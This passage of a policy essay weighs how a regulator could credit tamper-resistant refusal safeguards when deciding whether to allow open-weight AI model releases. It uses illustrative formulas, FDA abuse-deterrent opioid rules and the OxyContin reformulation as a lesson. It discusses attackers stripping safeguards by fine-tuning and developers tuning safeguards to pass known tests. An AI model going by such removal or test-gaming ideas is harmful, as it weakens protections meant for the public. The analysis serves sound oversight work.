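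This is a good argument for requiring safeguards, but it doesn't show how much credit they deserve. A regulator could accept it and still assess an open model as if nobody had trained it to refuse. The comparison with closed models also has limits, because a provider can close the account of a customer who misuses its fine-tuning service but can't cut off someone who has downloaded a model. MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail their assessment, so the review would need a pass mark. A model's result would depend heavily on whether the testers removed its refusals first, which MacCarthy doesn't discuss.

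Commey's welfare model, which assumes safeguards deter only opportunistic users, gives the requirement some numerical support. In the baseline case, release scores −1.11 with safeguards and −1.96 without them (higher is better). The inputs are illustrative. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, release without safeguards was the best of four policies in only 6.8 per cent.

Developers might respond to this rule by adding the cheapest safeguard that satisfies it, since a better one would earn them no extra credit. A regulator can partly prevent this by setting a minimum standard. For example, the model might have to keep refusing dangerous requests after ordinary, harmless customisation, which would at least protect against accidental removal of the safeguard.

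#### Credit against named attackers

A third option is to count a safeguard only against the classes of attacker that lack the resources to remove it. This fits the evidence well because a durability test measures resistance to an attacker with a stated budget. Zhang proposes describing each attacker by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Evaluators would write this description before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. The developer then couldn't choose an attacker that the safeguard happened to stop after seeing the results.

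The difficulty is that attackers share copies of a model once its safeguards have been removed. Tse and colleagues point out that a single open release exposes a model to every class of attacker at once, with no way to exclude some of them. The regulator can reduce the credit according to the chance that a stripped copy will circulate, but the credit for stopping small groups then depends mainly on what better-equipped people do.

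#### Credit for a fixed period

The regulator could instead credit a safeguard for a set number of months, provided that named defenders have a plan for using them. This rule is the closest to what delay can achieve, and Commey gives a formula that helps to judge whether a plan is realistic. It covers a period when only selected defenders have the model, and gives the chance that they finish deploying their protections before adversaries get an equally useful model elsewhere:

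*P* = *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Here *τ* is the length of the period in years. Defenders need an average of 1/*μ* years, and adversaries need an average of 1/*λ* years to find a substitute. With Commey's baseline values, defenders need about five months and adversaries just over a year, so a one-year period succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If defenders need two years and adversaries three months, the chance of success falls to 11 per cent, and lengthening the period hardly changes it.

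The weights remain public after the credit runs out, so the regulator can't extend the protection if defenders fall behind schedule. It can avoid much of this problem by allowing publication only when it expects the model to be acceptable without its safeguard by the end of the credited period. Before publication, the developer could offer the model through its own servers or to vetted defenders. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in roughly this order, according to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write. Security partners got access first, then a wider group, and the weights came last. But the weights followed the August launch by only about two weeks, which left very little time to fix anything.

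#### Credit as a margin

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should have a lower danger threshold for capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and its developer can't monitor them. They don't give figures, but if the threshold were, for example, 70 for closed models and 50 for open ones, a regulator could raise it by part of the 20-point difference for an open model with a durable safeguard.

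This rule limits the effect of mistakes, because even if the safeguard turns out to be worthless, the regulator has moved the limit by only a few points. Developers would also know in advance how much they could gain. However, the size of the margin is a policy choice that can easily be mistaken for a technical one, and a single margin would treat help with fraud the same as help with a pandemic virus. The regulator could publish and explain a separate margin for each kind of risk, and set it at zero where one successful misuse could kill very large numbers of people.

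### A simple discount

Three of these rules need an estimate of how much a safeguard is worth. A rough one multiplies three numbers:

credit = *a* × *n* × *r*

The credit is *a* × *n* × *r*, where *a* is the share of the risk that comes from attackers who lack the resources to remove the safeguard, *n* is the chance that no unsafeguarded copy circulates during the credited period, and *r* is the chance that the durability claim is right. With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, the credit is 0.144, or about 14 per cent. The table, whose figures are also illustrative, changes one input at a time and holds the other two fixed.

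| Input changed | Lower value | Higher value | Perfect value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of risk from attackers priced out (0.6) | 0.3 gives 7% | 0.9 gives 22% | 1 gives 24% |
| Chance that no copy circulates (0.3) | 0.1 gives 5% | 0.6 gives 29% | 1 gives 48% |
| Chance that the claim is right (0.8) | 0.5 gives 9% | 0.95 gives 17% | 1 gives 18% |

The credit is proportional to each input, but the inputs of 0.6 and 0.8 can't double because neither can exceed 1. In this example, only a better chance of keeping stripped copies out of circulation could add much credit. Better testing would add less than four percentage points, although it might also show that the claim was wrong.

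The model that scores 4 with its safeguard and 76 without it needs 36 per cent credit to meet a limit of 50. If the chance that no copy circulates is 30 per cent, the model would get at most 30 per cent credit and fail, even if removing the safeguard were too expensive for every attacker and the durability claim were certain. With the original values for the other two inputs, the chance that no copy circulates would have to be about 75 per cent for the model to pass.

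The inputs also affect one another. If the durability claim is wrong, a stripped copy is more likely to appear, so the regulator should estimate *n* on the assumption that the claim is right. The formula is cautious in one respect, because it gives no credit for the months before an early failure. In two others it is generous:

- It ignores rival models. If a stripped rival already scores 60, the new safeguard can protect only 16 points instead of 72, and 14 per cent credit is worth 2.3 points instead of 10.4.
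- It covers only the credited period. If that period is six months and the regulator counts harm over two years, the average credit is less than 4 per cent.

### One model under all five rules

Suppose the developer of the example model claims six months of protection. Defenders have six months' warning before the planned release and need a year to prepare. Full preparation would prevent 60 per cent of the harm. The three inputs to the discount are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, and the limit for open models is 50. These numbers are also invented.

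| Rule | Assessment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | 76 | Refuse |
| Safeguards required but never relied on | 76 | Refuse |
| Named attackers, ignoring shared copies | 76 − 0.6 × 72 ≈ 33 | Allow |
| Named attackers, with the full discount | 76 − 0.144 × 72 ≈ 66 | Refuse |
| Fixed period | 76 × 0.4 ≈ 30 once defenders are ready | Allow after a four-month wait |
| Margin | 76, against a limit raised from 50 to 53 | Refuse |

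Only the rule that ignores shared copies allows immediate release, and it is the hardest to defend. The requirement to include safeguards makes no difference to this model, but it would to one that scored 45 without them. Under the no-credit rule, the developer could publish that model with no refusals.

For the fixed period, the regulator has to decide how many of the six claimed months to credit. The chance that the safeguard lasts all six is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 per cent. If the risk of a copy appearing is the same every month, the chance that the safeguard lasts two months is about 54 per cent. A regulator willing to accept roughly even odds could credit two months. Together with the six months' warning, this gives defenders eight of the twelve months they need, so the developer would wait another four before publishing. A stricter regulator would credit nothing and require a six-month wait,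 so in this example the safeguard shortens the wait by at most two months.

### How the FDA credits deterrence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already gives a kind of partial credit to protections that people can defeat. Some opioid painkillers come in pills that are hard to crush or dissolve, which makes them harder to snort or inject. The FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), its guidance for manufacturers, defines abuse-deterrent properties as those shown to deter abuse meaningfully, even if they don't prevent it completely. It describes four categories of evidence, each of which has a rough equivalent for AI models:

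| Category | What the manufacturer studies | Rough equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory | How much effort it takes to defeat the pill's protection | A tampering test with a stated budget |
| 2. Pharmacokinetic | How much of the drug reaches the body after tampering, and how quickly | How much dangerous ability the attacked model recovers |
| 3. Clinical abuse potential | How much test subjects like the drug after tampering | Whether people get useful help from the attacked model |
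| 4. After sale | Whether abuse, addiction, overdoses and deaths fall | Stripped copies, actual misuse and switching to other models |

In the third category, subjects rate a drug from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. If a subject gives the ordinary drug a score of *C* and the deterrent version a score of *T*, the reduction is:

(*C* − *T*) / (*C* − 50)

Scores of 90 and 70 therefore give a reduction of 50 per cent. One analysis the FDA suggests tests whether more than half of the subjects achieve a chosen reduction. A similar test would be too lenient for a model safeguard, because one successful attacker can supply everyone else.

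The evidence determines what the manufacturer may claim on the label. Studies done before sale can support a statement that a product's properties are expected to deter a particular kind of abuse, such as injection. The label must add that abuse is still possible and that the studies may not fully predict what happens in practice. To claim that a product has reduced abuse, the manufacturer needs data from after the product went on sale. The FDA requires studies that collect this data for every opioid with a deterrence claim. It may also order a new label if the studies don't confirm the benefit, if people switch to a more dangerous way of taking the drug, or if they learn to defeat the protection.

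The FDA doesn't set a fixed size for a meaningful effect in abuse-deterrent opioids, because it expects the technology to improve. It says manufacturers should compare a new product with approved deterrent versions of the same opioid, and a product that resists abuse less well may not qualify for a deterrence claim. A regulator of AI models could use the same approach to raise its standard for the durability of safeguards over time.

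The credit has a narrow purpose, however. RAPS's *FDA Finalizes Approach to Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* notes that the guidance doesn't make deterrence a condition of approval. The closest equivalent in AI would be to let a developer advertise a durability rating, which is a much smaller step than using the rating to decide whether the developer may publish the weights.

### What happened after OxyContin changed

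OxyContin, a painkiller made by Purdue Pharma, releases its active ingredient over 12 hours. People who misused the original version could crush the pill to get the whole dose at once. The FDA approved a version that was harder to crush in April 2010, and Purdue stopped shipping the old one that August. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports that misuse of OxyContin in a national survey fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014. The new pill was a success if judged by misuse of OxyContin itself.

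Over the same four years, heroin deaths in the United States rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Alpert and colleagues compared states to find out whether the new pill was responsible. If it was, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common, since more people there would have been looking for a replacement. That is what happened, starting the year after the change. Before 2010, heroin deaths had followed nearly the same path in states with high and low misuse.

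For each percentage point by which the new pill reduced OxyContin misuse, there were 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Extrapolating this relationship to the whole country suggests that the new pill may explain up to 80 per cent of the increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The team found no effect on total overdose deaths. The results held up when the team excluded Florida, which was closing clinics that prescribed opioids too freely, and when it adjusted for state prescription-monitoring programmes.

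Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They searched monthly data for when each trend changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. The change was largest in states with both high use of oxycodone, the drug in OxyContin, and an established heroin market. Each opioid death prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

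The longer-term results look worse. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the states up to 2017. States with more OxyContin misuse before the change had larger increases in deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine, and their overall overdose rates rose too. Supporters of the new pill could hope for the opposite, that fewer people would become dependent and deaths would eventually fall. The study attributes the increases to the growth of illegal drug markets after users moved to them.

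Alpert and colleagues describe a small survey of how individuals reacted. Of 153 OxyContin users, 33 per cent said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 per cent of that group had switched to heroin. Only 3 per cent had stopped misusing drugs altogether. The sample wasn't random, so these percentages may not apply to users in general.

Not everyone accepts that the new pill caused most of the rise in heroin deaths. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the evidence as mixed and cites research that found people were moving to heroin before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also saw a slight rise in heroin deaths from 2007, but argue that an earlier trend can't explain such a sharp change in 2010. The timing and the comparison between states make a large effect likely, though the share of the rise that the pill caused is less certain.

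The protection also did not prevent the most common form of misuse, which was swallowing too many whole pills. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* notes that snorting, smoking or injecting pills was not a factor in most opioid-related deaths in Canada. A model safeguard could fail in the same way if it stopped fine-tuning but most attackers used another method.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Many of the people who switched were dependent on opioids, and heroin was more dangerous than the product it replaced. An attacker who can't use a new model may settle for an older, weaker one, in which case the safeguard has still prevented some harm. But older unprotected models stay online, whereas Purdue could withdraw the old pill. The main lesson for a release rule is that regulators should measure misuse across all the models available to an attacker, not just the one with the new safeguard.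 Misuse of one product fell by 40 per cent, which would seem to justify considerable credit, but total overdose deaths did not fall.

### Details a workable rule needs

#### A cap

A cap limits the damage if the estimates behind the credit are wrong. Suppose the regulator caps credit at 25 per cent. A model that scores 4 with its safeguard could then pass a limit of 50 only if it scored 65 or less without the safeguard. The model that scores 76 would fail even with the best durability result ever recorded. If a safeguard turned out to be worthless, the regulator would have made a serious mistake, but the model it let through would score no more than 65.

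The cap, like the margin, should be lower for more severe harms, and for the same reason. It should also apply to all of a developer's releases combined. Otherwise, a developer could release five models that each reach the cap and together add far more risk than the regulator meant to accept.

#### An expiry date

Credit should expire because removal gets cheaper over time, as the protected-period formula shows. An expiry date can't withdraw a model that has already been published, but it is still useful in three ways. Permission to publish can lapse if the developer doesn't use it within, say, six months, so that nobody publishes a model based on an old test. Defenders can treat the date as their deadline. Expiry also prevents the developer from using the same test result to claim credit for a later model.

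The regulator should also assess the model as of the expiry date, giving no credit for the safeguard but counting the protections defenders will probably have by then. If the model would still be over the limit, the temporary credit is a poor reason to publish it, because publication can't be undone.

#### Triggers for re-testing

Some events should prompt a new test before the credit expires. Tse and colleagues recommend re-testing after any significant change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools and agent abilities, or form of release. Those are all changes by the developer. Since the danger also depends on what attackers can do, a rule needs some outside triggers as well:

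| Event | If the weights are still private | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changes the model | Repeat the affected tests | Treat the changed model as a new release |
| Someone publishes a new kind of tampering | Test the safeguard against it | Test it and warn defenders of the result |
| Someone defeats the same safeguard in another model | Suspend the credit | Assume that the protected period may be ending |
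| Removal cost falls to half the certified figure | Recalculate the credit | Bring forward the defenders' deadline |
| An equally capable model appears without the safeguard | Recalculate what the safeguard adds | End the credited period |

The half-price trigger is arbitrary, but a regulator has to choose some figure in advance, or every fall in price will start an argument.

#### Later versions

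A new version shouldn't inherit credit from the previous one, because even a small change to training can weaken a safeguard. The verifier could start with the attacks that came closest to succeeding on the previous version and run the full set only if the results differed. If the new version were less resistant than the old one, it would earn no credit, much as the FDA may deny a deterrence claim to an opioid that is easier to tamper with than an approved one.

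Versions modified by other people need a different rule, since thousands of people may modify a popular model. Under the European Union's approach, which Tse and colleagues describe, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider once the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A similar rule would require a new durability test from a company that made the model much better at biology and published the result, but not from a hospital that fine-tuned it to write medical notes.

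#### If the safeguard fails early

The regulator and the developer should agree on an emergency plan before publication, because no one can withdraw the model afterwards. The plan should name the people who will watch for copies with the safeguard removed and the defenders they will warn. The developer could give those defenders its strongest available model and help them finish the most urgent work first. The developer should also hold back any unreleased model that relies on the same safeguard. Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them, so a regulator might also require the developer to set aside money for repairs.

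Hosting sites and cloud companies can make copies of models stripped of their safeguards harder to find and run. MacCarthy argues that a US ban could reach companies such as Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary users would find them much less attractive. This would probably deter some casual users, and it would matter more for very large models, which few people can run at home. But takedowns have had limited effect so far. MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach companies and users abroad, and proposes cooperation with other governments, particularly China's. Arranging that would take far longer than a stripped model takes to spread.

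### What each rule rewards

According to Casper and colleagues, tamper-resistance research can realistically do no more than make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. A rule that gives no credit for delay therefore doesn't reward the best result the researchers expect. They also describe research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited. A developer might still pay for such work to protect its reputation or prevent accidents, but it could more easily justify the cost if a better safeguard allowed an earlier release.

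Drug companies invested in deterrence when regulators encouraged it. Evans and colleagues report that 129 products with abuse-deterrent designs were in development by September 2014. The FDA didn't issue its final guidance until seven months later, so the guidance can't have been the only cause, but the agency was already promoting such products. It is unclear whether this investment reduced harm, given what happened after OxyContin was reformulated.

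OxyContin's earlier history shows the danger of giving credit too easily. When the original pill came out in 1996, FDA officials thought its slow release would make it less attractive to people who misused drugs. Alpert and colleagues write that the label falsely described the pill as less prone to abuse, and that Purdue made this claim central to its marketing. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to misleading people about the risk of addiction.

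Generous credit also gives developers a reason to design safeguards for the test. If permission to publish is worth $40 million to a developer, and a good durability result raises the chance of permission by 20 percentage points, the result is worth $8 million. A durable safeguard that costs $5 million would then leave a gain of $3 million. One tuned to pass the known test might cost only $500,000 and leave a gain of $7.5 million, which would give the developer a strong incentive to choose it over the durable one.

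Independent verifiers can change that calculation. If they catch a share *q* of imitations, the expected gain in millions of dollars from building one is:

8 × (1 − *q*) − 0.5

The expected gain from an imitation falls below $3 million once verifiers catch more than about 56 per cent of imitations. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that a durable safeguard always passes. Doubling the value of a good result to $16 million would lower that share to about 28 per cent, because a developer caught with an imitation would lose more. But a developer that couldn't build a durable safeguard would still expect to gain from an imitation unless verifiers caught about 97 per cent of them, up from 94 per cent.
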